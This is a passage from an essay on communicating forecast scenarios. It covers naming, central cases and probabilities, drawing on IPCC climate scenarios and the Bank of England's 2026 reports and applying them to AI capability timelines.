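The newest set of scenarios will probably be central to the IPCC's next assessment. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe seven scenarios and name them after their emissions: High, High-to-Low, Medium, Medium-to-Low, Low, Very Low and Low-to-Negative. They consider emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible, citing the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Each scenario also has a stated policy assumption. Medium keeps policies as they were in 2025, and High assumes that governments roll theirs back. Since no scenario assumes a world without climate policy, the old ambiguity of "business as usual" has largely gone.

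The designers also dealt with priority tiers, another source of favourites. In the previous round, they had sorted eight scenarios into two tiers, and the four in the first tier became by far the most used. This time they put all seven scenarios in the first tier.

The name "Medium" may create a new problem, however. Hausfather gives a range of 1.6°C to 3.3°C for warming in 2100 across the seven scenarios, and the Medium scenario reaches 2.9°C. A reader who takes "medium" to mean the middle of that range, 2.45°C, will be nearly half a degree too low. The name reflects the scenario's emissions policy, which lies between rollback and tightening, rather than the temperatures that most people care about.

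The new names have not stopped people from calling the scenarios forecasts either. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, points out that Hausfather co-wrote a September newspaper article that used the word for the new set. Pielke is a persistent critic of how climate scientists use high scenarios, and suspects that the article indirectly revives RCP8.5. But Pielke is right that the scenarios are not forecasts, because Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to give any of the seven a probability. Hausfather was among those who objected to the label "business as usual", and if even a writer that careful about labels can use "forecasts", others will too.

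### Whether an even number helps

The economist Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, made the same argument as the SRES team. Taylor (2026), a current member, repeated it in June in *Central reservations*, saying that an odd number of scenarios can be unfortunate if people wrongly take the middle one to be central. Taylor gave no evidence that people do this, but the Bank's three scenarios of April 2026 show how it could mislead them. The traditional baseline that Taylor reconstructed fell between the mildest scenario and the middle one.

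Consumer researchers have documented a similar tendency, the compromise effect, in which shoppers choose a product more often when it sits between two more extreme ones. This makes Goodhart's argument more plausible, but it isn't a direct test, because choosing a product is different from deciding what to believe. Compromise is often a sensible way for shoppers to decide what they want, but readers of a forecast may be less drawn to the middle number when a more alarming one is beside it.

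The climate record is a rough test of this remedy, and an even number of scenarios did not reliably keep users from favoring one. The 1992 set that made the SRES team wary had six scenarios, and users still picked out a middle one. There were four RCPs, and users focused on the top one. After SRES, users did use two or three scenarios, but SRES also had neutral titles and explicit advice to use several families, so the change can't be attributed entirely to the even number.

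An even number of variants is still worth choosing because it removes one cue, the presence of a middle variant, but not if that means adding a variant nobody needs or dropping a useful one. An extra run of an AI forecast usually takes far fewer resources than an extra climate simulation, so the limit is how many variants readers can tell apart.

### What "optimistic" and "conservative" mean for AI

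AI forecasters seldom write "business as usual", but the words they use are at least as ambiguous. "Optimistic" can describe fast progress or a good outcome. In the running example, an investor in AI companies would call the row that reaches 1,728 hours in June 2028 optimistic, while someone who thinks society needs time to prepare would use the word for the row that reaches it in June 2030. "Pessimistic" is ambiguous in the same way. Climate scenarios mostly avoid this problem because few people hope for more warming, whereas people who expect powerful AI disagree about whether they want it soon.

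"Conservative" is worse, because both of its meanings are technical. In research, a conservative estimate avoids overclaiming, which for AI means slow progress and a late date. In engineering, a conservative assumption errs on the side of safety, so a bridge designer assumes heavy loads. In Davidson's slides on takeoff speed, the conservative case lasts 16 years and the aggressive case half a year. Someone planning safeguards should treat the half-year case as the conservative one, since safeguards ready in time for a fast takeoff will also be ready for a slow one. "Aggressive" is a little clearer when it describes a timeline, but an "aggressive policy scenario" could mean heavy spending on AI or strict regulation of it, which would move the date in opposite directions.

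In AI forecasting, the equivalent of "business as usual" is "if current trends continue". METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and the long-run doubling time of about seven months can both be called current trends, but they give dates 21 months apart in the running example. A third forecaster could extrapolate the shortening of the doubling time and get an earlier date than either. A publisher who labels one row "current trend" hides this disagreement from readers.

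### Relabelling the running example

The alternative is to name each row after the assumption that sets it apart:

| Usual label | Label by assumption | Horizon reaches 1,728 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive or optimistic | Doubling every 3 months (slightly faster than METR's latest estimate) | June 2028 |
| Central or medium | Doubling every 4 months (Kokotajlo's estimate in early 2026) | December 2028 |
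| Conservative or pessimistic | Doubling every 7 months (roughly the long-run pace) | June 2030 |

The new labels work for both the investor and the safety planner, and readers can check them against evidence. They also stay accurate for longer. In early 2025, when the long-run pace was the usual reference, a four-month doubling time would have looked aggressive, but it is now slower than the rate METR measures. A chart from that time that labeled its four-month line "aggressive" would mislead readers today. The label "doubling every 4 months" would still be correct, even if the comparison in brackets needed an update.

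"RCP8.5" was also a neutral and precise name, but it did not stop the misreading. The number describes a result, the warming effect in 2100, and means nothing to most readers, so they nicknamed the scenario "business as usual". The assumptions behind it were much easier to judge. Pielke quotes a description of RCP8.5 as a scenario in which coal use roughly quintuples by 2100, and a scenario labelled "coal use quintuples" would have been hard to call business as usual. For the same reason, the best label for a variant is the assumption that a sceptical reader would want to dispute, and "Variant C" or "the 42-month case" would be a poor name for the bottom row.

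Renaming the rows leaves the four-month row in the middle, where some readers will take it for the best guess. One remedy is to borrow the SRES grid and vary two things at once. Suppose the date that matters is when AI could take over a certain job, and forecasters disagree about whether that needs a horizon of 1,728 hours or one eight times as long, which takes three more doublings:

| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
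|---|---|---|
| Job needs 1,728 hours | December 2028 | June 2030 |
| Job needs 13,824 hours | December 2029 | March 2032 |

No cell is in the middle, and a reader who wants to pick one has to take a position on two questions. The grid also shows that the questions interact, because the higher threshold adds 12 months at the faster pace and 21 at the slower. But a grid only suits a forecast with two disputed assumptions that matter about equally. If one assumption dominates, a plain list is easier to read, and three useful rows are better than adding a fourth just to make the number even.

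Row labels cover only what differs between the variants. All the dates above also depend on the doubling time staying constant and on nobody deliberately slowing AI development, which a reader who sees only "doubling every 7 months" may not realize. Conditions that every row shares belong in the title of the table or chart, where they are more likely to be copied along with it.

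## Deciding whether to publish a central case

A publisher can deliberately choose a central case or decline to offer one. The Bank of England did both in 2026, three months apart, under the same nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee. The committee sets Bank Rate, the UK's main interest rate, to keep inflation at 2%. Every quarter the Bank publishes a report on where the economy may go over the next three years, and for about three decades one central forecast dominated the report.

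### Central forecasts and fan charts

The Bank drew its central forecast inside a fan chart, whose shaded bands widen further into the future. The outcome should fall in the darkest, central band 30 times in 100. Each of the two pairs of lighter bands should contain it another 30 times, so the whole fan should contain it 90 times in 100. The Bank bases the fan's width on the size of its past errors. The committee also used to make the fan wider on one side when it thought the risks were greater there.

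The Bank bases its central line on the path of interest rates implied by financial markets, whether or not the committee agrees with that path. If the forecast shows inflation ending below 2%, readers can infer that the committee thinks the market's path is too high and will probably set lower rates. The central case has therefore sometimes been a future that the Bank did not intend to bring about.

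In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), found that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate in recent years, by about as much as those of other central banks and UK forecasters. He advised the committee to put less emphasis on the central forecast, drop fan charts and regularly publish alternative scenarios. He argued that the central forecast might not reflect the committee's own outlook, and that a single path does not explain why the committee chose one interest rate over another. He still wanted the Bank to publish the central forecast alongside the scenarios.

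### April 2026: three scenarios and no forecast

In April 2026 the Bank of England went further than Bernanke had advised. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios, A, B and C, and no central forecast. War in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, and nobody knew how far they would rise or for how long. The only recent precedent was in May 2020, early in the pandemic, when the Bank published a single "illustrative scenario". Taylor points out that, unlike any of the April scenarios, that one was still the committee's collective best guess.

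The scenarios differed mainly in their assumptions about the path of energy prices and the strength of "second-round effects". These effects occur when workers respond to higher energy prices by seeking higher pay and firms respond by raising other prices, so that inflation outlasts the original shock.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price per barrel | Peaks at $108, ends at $72 | Peaks at $108, ends at $81 | Peaks at $130, ends at $92 |
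| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong and persistent |
| Peak inflation | 3.6%, late 2026 | 3.7%, late 2026 | 6.2%, early 2027 |
| Inflation in mid-2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in mid-2028 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Scenario A takes energy prices from futures markets, as the Bank's central forecasts normally do. Scenario B uses futures prices for six months, then a path halfway between futures prices and a constant price. In Scenario A, households also cut their spending by more than they usually would, and this weak demand is the Bank's reason for assuming no second-round effects.

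All three scenarios use the interest rate path that markets implied in April. This assumption matters most for C, because Bank staff calculated that Bank Rate might rise from 3.75% to about 5.25% by early 2027 in that scenario, which would lower the inflation peak. Even if C's energy prices came true, the Bank would expect inflation to peak below 6.2%, because the committee would probably raise rates.

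### How people read A, B and C

The committee members knew the scenarios well but disagreed about which to believe. Each wrote a paragraph for the minutes in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the governor, put most weight on B, with slightly weaker second-round effects, and some weight on C. Sarah Breeden and Clare Lombardelli also leaned towards B. Dave Ramsden weighted A and B equally, while Alan Taylor favoured a path between A and one built on the Bank's standard assumptions. Megan Greene thought inflation might end up between B and C. Catherine Mann expected stronger second-round effects than the scenarios contained. Huw Pill, the only member to vote for a rate rise, thought the risks in all three scenarios were towards stronger second-round effects. Swati Dhingra did not strongly favour any of the scenarios.

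B therefore had three clear supporters out of nine, though one was the governor. If the Bank had published B as its central forecast, readers would have had no reason to suspect how far the other six were from it, or that they differed from it in both directions.

The Bank labelled its scenarios only with letters, so journalists had to decide how to describe them. In a summary for Reuters, Milliken (2026) labelled A "least inflationary" and C "most inflationary" and left B without a label. He also wrote that households in A would "prioritise spending", where the Bank had written "saving". This error reversed the assumption about demand that distinguishes A, and it shows how easily a summary by someone else can misstate a scenario's conditions. investingLive's *A slew of BOE officials are speaking including BOE head Bailey* (2026), a market-news post from May, called the three scenarios mild,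 moderate and severe, and B "the moderate case". Some coverage kept the condition, as in Alliance News' headline *BoE MPC members see higher rates should energy shock persist* (2026).

Analysts in the City of London complained about the Bank of England's scenarios or built their own. Pepperstone's *April 2026 BoE Review* (2026) objected that a peak anywhere between 3.6% and 6.2% gave readers no signal. Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* took B's inflation path for 2026 and 2027 and added a fall in output, which would push inflation well below target from 2028. It also accused the Bank of skewing "all alternative scenarios" towards inflation, and named B and C. That wording makes sense only if A is the baseline, which is a reasonable reading because A was the one that used market prices. Khaleej Times' *Bank of England holds rates, warns of inflation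 threat from Iran war* quoted bank economists' own interest-rate forecasts. Citi expected no change through 2026, while Berenberg thought cuts might resume towards the end of the year if the Strait of Hormuz reopened soon.

So readers used B as a reference point, but it is harder to find anyone calling it the Bank's forecast. In May Dhingra judged that interest rates were already high enough that they would not need to rise if B came true. The Bank noted that markets had raised their expected path for Bank Rate by about 0.55 percentage points since February, which was within the range that simple policy rules suggested for B. The market participants whom the Bank surveys seem to have been the most careful readers. Asked where Bank Rate would end the year under each scenario, they gave answers that Taylor considered consistent with how the committee would react. That is encouraging, but the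 respondents were professionals, and the survey kept the scenarios apart by asking about one at a time.

### July 2026: the central projection returns

Three months later, the Bank of England brought back a central case in its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for July. A majority of the committee accepted the central projection as a reasonable baseline, which is a lower standard than a best guess and easier for nine people to agree on. The projection combined energy prices from futures markets with moderate second-round effects, and showed inflation peaking at 3.2% in late 2026.

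The two scenarios beside the central projection were named for how they compared with it. The "milder" one used the slightly lower energy prices of early July, just after the US and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding, and assumed no second-round effects. Inflation peaked at 3.0%. In the "adverse" one, oil cost about 30% more than in the central projection and gas about 60% more, second-round effects were much stronger, and inflation peaked at 4.5%.

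The Bank also kept its fan charts, against Bernanke's advice, but stopped skewing them. Their width is now based only on forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic. The committee still judged that inflation was more likely to be too high than too low, but it showed this through the scenarios instead. Inflation peaks 1.3 points above the central projection's peak in one scenario and only 0.2 points below it in the other. A fan chart copied without the scenarios therefore shows balanced risks, which was not the committee's view.

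Energy prices kept rising after July, and in the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) the committee expected inflation of around 5% by the middle of 2027, above the peak in July's adverse scenario. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, gave a single number in the headline of its press release, *Bank pushes up inflation peak to 4.9 per cent*. Three weeks later Bailey told MPs that the peak would be lower if oil and gas prices held, according to *Inflation peak could be lower if energy prices hold, says Bailey* (Ingham, 2026). A single number was easier to report than three scenarios, but it depended just as much on energy prices.

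### Taylor's case for a baseline

In his June speech Taylor argued that leaving out the central forecast does not get rid of it. To build a scenario, staff have to start from some path and change something. In a footnote he writes the forecast as F = f(D; M), where D is the data fed into the model, such as energy prices, and M is the model's parameters, such as how strongly wages respond to inflation. For small changes,

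dF = f_D dD + f_M dM.

The change in the forecast is the effect of the new data plus the effect of the new parameters. Both effects are changes from a baseline, which Taylor calls the central forecast. He adds that if it is biased, every scenario built on it will be biased too.

The formula shows that modellers need a starting point, but that starting point need not be anyone's best guess. Taylor reconstructed the missing baseline using futures prices and the usual judgement about second-round effects, and called it Scenario T, for "traditional". Bank staff could have published it in April, but judging by the minutes, few members would have believed it. Three leaned towards Scenario B, Greene and Mann expected more inflation than B implied, and Taylor put most weight between T and the milder Scenario A.

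He also argued that households, firms and investors need a sense of the most likely path to interpret news. If the central bank does not supply one, he warned, "others will fill the vacuum", by which he meant markets, commentators and other policymakers. The best evidence for this is the committee's own behaviour. The governor told the public which scenario he favoured, Greene used a speech to describe a more worrying path than B, and Taylor published T eight weeks after the Bank had chosen not to. The rate forecasts that economists offered in April are weak evidence, since economists offer them after every meeting.

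When no central case is published, it matters who chooses the baseline, because different baselines imply different interest rates. Taylor thought rates should resume falling under T, while Ramsden said he would consider raising them under B.

### What the three scenarios hid

Taylor also showed what readers lose when a publisher changes two assumptions together. He put the scenarios in a three-by-three table, with energy prices in the rows and second-round effects in the columns. Greene's path, M, has the same energy prices as scenario B but stronger second-round effects.

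| Energy prices | No second-round effects | Central judgement | Stronger second-round effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market futures | **A** | T | |
| More persistent shock | | **B** | M |
| Adverse shock | | | **C** |

The Bank had published only the diagonal cells, shown in bold. Inflation in mid-2027 is 2.4 percentage points higher in C than in B, but readers can't tell from those cells how much of the difference would remain if energy prices rose as in C and wages responded only as in B. The extra cells separate the effect of energy prices from second-round effects. Moving from T to B changes only energy prices. Moving from A to T mainly changes the second-round effects, although A also assumes weaker household spending.

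The April report gave part of the answer. The Bank estimated that higher energy prices directly added 1.3 percentage points to inflation in scenario C in mid-2027, and that second-round effects added 0.2 points in scenario B during the second year. But a breakdown of one scenario doesn't show what would happen under a neighbouring combination of the two assumptions, where they might interact differently.

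Taylor filled in all nine cells using rough calculations. Over the first year, the size of the energy shock accounted for most of the differences between paths. The strength of second-round effects mattered mainly in the second and third years, so the committee would learn little about it from early data. He conceded that a chart with nine lines was less simple, and that the diagonal "may not be a choice but an inevitability", since a large energy shock may itself cause strong second-round effects. The committee had made the same judgement in April. If that judgement is right, the bottom-left cell, a severe shock with no effect on wages, is close to impossible, and publishing it on equal terms with the others would mislead readers. The off-diagonal cells are most useful for explaining the main scenarios, perhaps in an appendix.

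### The case for doing without

Bernanke's reasons for playing down the central forecast are stronger when uncertainty is extreme. A central path encourages readers to ask whether the Bank was right. Scenarios show what the committee would do if energy prices doubled, which is more useful to know. Staff can also use scenarios afterwards, rerunning an old forecast with the energy prices that actually occurred to see how much of the error remains. When the Bank did this for the inflation peak of 2022, energy prices and other global factors explained much of its forecast error.

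The April scenarios also look better in hindsight than a central forecast would have. T lay between A and B, which puts its inflation for mid-2027 at roughly 3%, but by November the committee expected about 5%. C, at 5.6%, had at least shown readers what such a year might look like. But July's central projection did no worse than T would have. The range failed in July because the Bank had replaced C with a less severe adverse scenario. A forecaster can publish an extreme scenario with or without a central forecast, so the episode is a better argument for keeping the extreme scenario than for dropping the central forecast.

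Bernanke and Taylor agree on more than their emphasis suggests. Both want scenarios and a central forecast, and both distrust the market's interest-rate path as a forecasting assumption. They disagree about how prominent the central forecast should be and about fan charts, which Taylor defends as a reminder that any single line is fragile. Neither recommended what the Bank did in April, though Taylor reported that the public reaction was mostly positive.

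Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank, has warned against publishing a separate scenario for each committee member, which would be one way to avoid choosing a central case. Judging by the April minutes, this would work badly. Several members differed only in how much weight they gave to the same two or three paths, so many of the nine scenarios would have been nearly identical, and readers would have spent their effort working out which members were more worried. A paragraph from each member conveyed the disagreement more briefly.

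### What carries over to AI forecasts

Bean's warning applies less to a handful of co-authors. The committee has to agree on one interest rate, so it needs some shared account of the outlook to explain its vote. People who write an AI forecast together don't have to make a joint decision, so they can publish separate settings for each forecaster, as the AI Futures Project does. This is readable with three authors, but with nine it would have the problems Bean warned about.

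Taylor's claim that a baseline always exists is true of each author but not of the group. Kokotajlo and Lifland each have their own date for the Automated Coder, and the AI Futures Project has no unpublished third date from which theirs depart. Taylor's warning about the vacuum is more worrying, because a journalist who needs one date will take it from whichever author is most prominent.

Using the July wording, co-authors could publish one reference path without pretending to agree on it. They could describe it as a path that most of them consider reasonable, and each add a few sentences on how they would change it. In the running example, the reference might be a doubling time of four months. One author might prefer 3.6 months because it is METR's most recent measurement, and another might keep four months but think the job in question needs a longer time horizon.

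Other parts of the Bank's practice don't transfer to AI forecasting. The Bank takes its energy path from futures markets, so no member has to defend it, but no such market exists for the doubling time of AI capability. The Bank can also set the width of a fan chart from two decades of quarterly errors, while AI forecasters have few resolved forecasts and must choose the width largely by judgement. An AI fan chart that looks like the Bank's will therefore suggest a track record that AI forecasters don't have. Taylor's concern with anchoring expectations doesn't transfer either, because a central bank wants people to expect inflation to return to its target, whereas a forecaster shouldn't steer readers towards a particular date.

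If a publisher showed only the earliest and latest dates from the running example's four-cell grid, December 2028 and March 2032, readers would see a 39-month gap but couldn't tell how much each assumption contributed to it. Adding the June 2030 cell shows that the slower pace accounts for 18 months of the gap and that raising the threshold at that pace accounts for the other 21.

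## Deciding whether to give the variants probabilities

A publisher can name every variant well and explain how they differ without telling readers how likely each one is. Climate scientists argued about this omission in 2001, and their arguments apply to any forecast that depends on what people decide to do.

### The dispute over the SRES scenarios

The IPCC team that wrote the SRES scenarios gave none of them a likelihood, because it considered the future inherently unpredictable and expected views to differ on which storylines were more likely. Climate modellers then used the scenarios to project between 1.4°C and 5.8°C of warming from 1990 to 2100, where the previous top figure had been 3.5°C. The new range caused controversy, as the IPCC (2007) recounted. It came with no likelihoods, even though some routes to high emissions, such as fast growth in both incomes and population, looked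 less likely than others.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that people have to judge how likely warming is before they can decide what to do about it. He thought that if experts gave no probabilities, users would choose scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. Users would also lack experts' techniques for controlling biases in judgement, a point the IPCC (2007) included when it summarized the debate in its volume on climate impacts.

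Two months later, two of the SRES authors, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was most likely. Scientists can narrow down a physical quantity such as climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, by comparing models with measurements. But emissions in 2080 depend on choices that people have not made yet, and nobody can rerun the century to count how often each choice occurs. The causes of emissions also depend on one another, so a modeller can't give population, income and technology separate probabilities and multiply them. Defenders of the SRES approach added that the IPCC's lead authors had all agreed that they knew of no method for giving probabilities to a 100-year forecast with wide enough acceptance to pass the IPCC's review.

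Other researchers supplied probabilities anyway. John Reilly and colleagues estimated a 90% range for warming of 1.1–4.5°C, and a second group estimated 1.7–4.9°C. Both upper limits are roughly a degree below 5.8°C, which was useful information for anyone who had been treating 5.8°C as an ordinary possibility.

But the second group had given the same probability to each of the 35 scenarios it used, because SRES gave no basis for different weights. Equal weights are not entirely neutral, because the result depends on whether they are applied to scenarios or to storylines. Of the 40 scenarios in SRES, 17 belonged to storyline A1 and six to A2. Weighting all 40 equally gives A1 a probability of 42.5% and A2 15%, while weighting the four storylines equally gives each of them 25%. The number of scenarios in a storyline reflected how many versions the modelling teams had run, and nobody had meant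 it as a measure of likelihood.

### How well the two arguments hold up

Users did what Schneider had predicted. Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, found that one author had used A1FI, the most fossil-intensive scenario group, as "business as usual". Some members of the SRES team had described B2 as "dynamics as usual" in their own papers. The team's official position was that all the scenarios were "equally possible", which is easy to misread as "equally probable".

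Users might not have adopted the experts' probabilities, however. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, expected decision-makers to find a set of probabilities most credible when it fitted their existing values and policies. They also worried that people would treat any published distribution as a true measure of what will happen, an example of what Alfred North Whitehead called misplaced concreteness. Schneider's argument therefore establishes that withholding probabilities has drawbacks, but publishing bad ones does too.

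Grübler and Nakicenovic's reply is most convincing for the late 21st century, the period the scenarios were meant for. It is weaker as a general rule about human choices, because bookmakers give odds on elections and traders on interest-rate decisions, and both can check their record. Physical uncertainties can also be hard to quantify. The SRES authors' allies listed the difficulty of agreeing on a range for climate sensitivity among their own reasons for withholding probabilities. Human and physical uncertainties therefore differ in degree, and the difficulty of giving probabilities depends on how much relevant evidence exists and how many undecided choices lie between now and the date in question. By that standard, it is much easier to give probabilities for an AI forecast for 2030 than for an emissions forecast for 2100.

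One part of the argument still applies to short forecasts. A government deciding whether to restrict AI development learns little from a forecaster's estimate of how likely it is to do so, since the decision is its own, but an investor would find the same estimate useful. So whether to give a human choice a probability depends partly on who is reading the forecast.

Forecasters can also know something about how likely a scenario is without knowing enough to give it a probability. Schenk and Lensink pointed out that several SRES scenarios have incomes per person growing by more than 3% a year for a hundred years, which would multiply them about nineteenfold. In the historical data they cited, no growth rate had exceeded 3% a year over even half a century. They thought the SRES team owed readers a reason to believe in such growth, though they did not conclude that it was impossible. By calling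 these scenarios "equally possible", the team withheld information it could have given.

### What people do when nobody gives them weights

Giving every option the same probability is a common habit outside climate science. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that people start by dividing probability equally among the possibilities in front of them, then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, answers leaned towards equal probabilities, both for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. The tendency was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis showed it too.

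The wording of a question alone can change the list of outcomes people consider. People asked how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week tend to think of two outcomes, yes and no, which suggests a probability of one half. If they are asked how likely it is that the hottest day next week will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven days, which suggests one seventh, even though the event is the same. In the first experiments of this kind, in 2003, 49% of the 53 people who got questions in the second form answered with an equal share for each option, compared with 19% of the 41 who got the first form.

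The effect persisted even when people had some real information. Other participants read part of a recommendation letter and judged the candidate's chance of getting a job. The median answer was 40% when the question suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a field of candidates.

These samples were small, but *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans and found the same pattern, though weaker, in most of the judgements. It found no consistent support for the pattern in a task where people chose between two rewards, one of which depended on an uncertain event. In the original study, 23% had taken the risky option under one wording and 11% under the other. A list of variants will therefore probably shift the probabilities that readers state, but the evidence that it will shift what they do is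 weaker. Letting people answer with a range doesn't remove the effect. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, the lower and upper limits that people gave also depended on how the question divided up the possibilities.

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, modelled such judgements as a weighted average of an equal share and the person's own evidence. With n options it can be written as

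judged probability = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × s,

where s is the probability that the evidence alone would support and λ is the pull of the equal share.

Suppose a reader of the running example has evidence supporting a 20% chance for the three-month row, and λ is 0.5. With three rows, the reader's answer is half of 33% plus half of 20%, or about 27%. Now suppose the publisher splits the fast case in two by adding a row for a doubling time of two and a half months. Fast rows now make up half the table, so the reader's total for them is half of 50% plus half of 20%, or 35%. The reader's estimate of the chance of fast progress has risen by about eight points, although the evidence hasn't changed.

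A publisher who tested both tables on similar readers could use the difference in their answers to estimate λ and remove its effect. The extra row raised the equal share for fast progress by 17 points and the readers' answer by eight, so λ must be about a half, and removing its effect gives the original 20%. Clemen and Ulu used their model to derive a simple method that analysts can use to reduce the bias.

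Thinking hard about each variant can also lead people to assign too much probability in total. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes experiments on the futures of Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and of Japan. Participants judged the chances of several outcomes, only one of which could happen, and some of them first worked through scenarios that led to each outcome. These participants found more of the outcomes plausible, and their probabilities added up to more than 100%. The effect was greatest among the people Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Their openness helped them forecast better than others in the rest of the research, but it made them easier to persuade here.

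Suppose a reader who has studied the three rows gives them 45%, 50% and 40%, a total of 135%. Dividing each number by 1.35 makes them add up to 100%, giving 33%, 37% and 30%, which is almost an equal split. The numbers are now consistent, but they reflect little more than the reader finding all three stories convincing. Detail makes this worse, because each added event makes the whole sequence less likely but often easier to imagine. A forecaster who publishes several month-by-month scenarios without probabilities should expect some readers to overestimate how likely each one is.

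### Weights in words

Publishers who distrust numbers often use words such as "likely" instead. Schenk and Lensink similarly recommended labelling each scenario by its plausibility, because they feared that full probability distributions would draw readers towards the most conventional scenarios. SRES's B1, for example, might have been called "extremely optimistic" about growth in poorer countries.

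The IPCC defines such words as ranges of probability. In its reports, "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "about as likely as not" between 33% and 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. In studies in the United States, David Budescu and colleagues asked people to read sentences from IPCC reports and give the probability they thought each one expressed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the definitions allow, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Interpretations also varied with readers' politics and their views on climate change.

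In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries, with more than 10,000 people reading in 17 languages. They also tested printing the numerical range beside the word. This brought readers' interpretations closer to the IPCC's definitions and reduced the differences between languages, though some misunderstanding remained. Writing "unlikely (less than 33%)" adds only a few characters, and it is better than writing "unlikely" and defining it in a table elsewhere.

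The IPCC's terms are better suited to describing single findings than to comparing variants. If a forecaster gives the three rows 40%, 35% and 25%, the first two are both "about as likely as not" and the third is "unlikely", so readers can't tell from the words which row is most likely. And if readers take "about as likely as not" to mean 50%, the first two rows add up to 100% and leave nothing for the third. A publisher who has the three percentages should print them.

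### Two sets of AI scenarios

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel of AI experts and gave them descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it can write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks. On average, the experts gave slow progress a 28% probability and rapid progress 23%, which leaves about half for the moderate scenario.

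These percentages are experts' forecasts of what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for 2030. The institute asked for shares because each scenario combines many achievements, and the real 2030 won't match any scenario exactly. This gives the question a clear answer, but a 23% share is not the same as a 23% chance. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it. Headline writers who report "a 23% chance of rapid progress" are assuming the second interpretation.

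The answers are still useful to readers, because the experts weighted the three scenarios unequally and gave substantial probability to both extremes. The large share for "moderate" is harder to interpret, since it might reflect the experts' evidence or a tendency to favor the middle option.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, took the SRES approach in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026). In its four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD treats all four as plausible and gives them no probabilities. That is understandable, because its member governments will make some of the decisions that determine the outcome.

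Readers who divide probability equally among the OECD's four scenarios will put 50% on progress slower than today's and 25% on acceleration. The OECD gave them no reason to do this, and if it had merged "stalls" with "slows", they would put only 33% on slower progress. Some evidence can help weigh the scenarios. METR's measured doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6, which counts against a stall having begun by late 2026, though it doesn't rule out one starting in 2028. An official body that won't give probabilities could still say that "plausible" doesn't mean "equally likely" and list such evidence under each scenario.

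### When probabilities are defensible

A forecaster first has to turn the variants into things that can have probabilities. Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme made this point about SRES in 2004. Any exact scenario has a probability close to zero, because there are infinitely many possible futures, but one that stands for a group of similar futures can be more or less likely than another. In the running example, nobody can sensibly give 35% to a doubling time of exactly four months. The forecaster needs ranges that don't overlap and that cover every possibility:

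| Average doubling time | Horizon reaches 1,728 hours | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3.5 months | Before September 2028 | 40% |
| 3.5 to 5.5 months | September 2028 to September 2029 | 35% |
| Over 5.5 months | After September 2029, or never | 25% |

The boundaries of the ranges matter as much as the percentages. METR's latest figure of 3.6 months is just inside the second range, and moving the boundary to 3.7 would put it in the first. Printing the ranges lets readers see this and later check which one the outcome fell into. A forecaster can also reduce the tendency to give every range the same probability by estimating the chance of arrival before each of a few dates, then calculating the ranges' probabilities from those estimates.

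Probabilities for ranges like these are defensible if the forecaster can point to relevant evidence, such as measured trends or a record on similar questions. They don't have to reflect a consensus. "Kokotajlo gives this 50%" describes one forecaster's belief, and it is still true if every other expert disagrees. The IPCC had difficulty because it wanted one set of numbers on behalf of a whole scientific community.

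If part of a forecast depends on a choice that nobody can sensibly weight, a publisher can treat that choice as a condition and give probabilities for the rest. In *Uncertainty Ranges for the IPCC SRES Scenarios*, Van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues ran a separate probability analysis within each SRES storyline. They estimated that emissions over the 21st century could total between 800 and 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon without climate policy. The range reflected both differences between storylines and uncertainty within them. In slides from 2014, Van Vuuren and Riahi doubted that anyone could say how likely strict climate policy was, but thought it much easier to give probabilities that assume such a policy.

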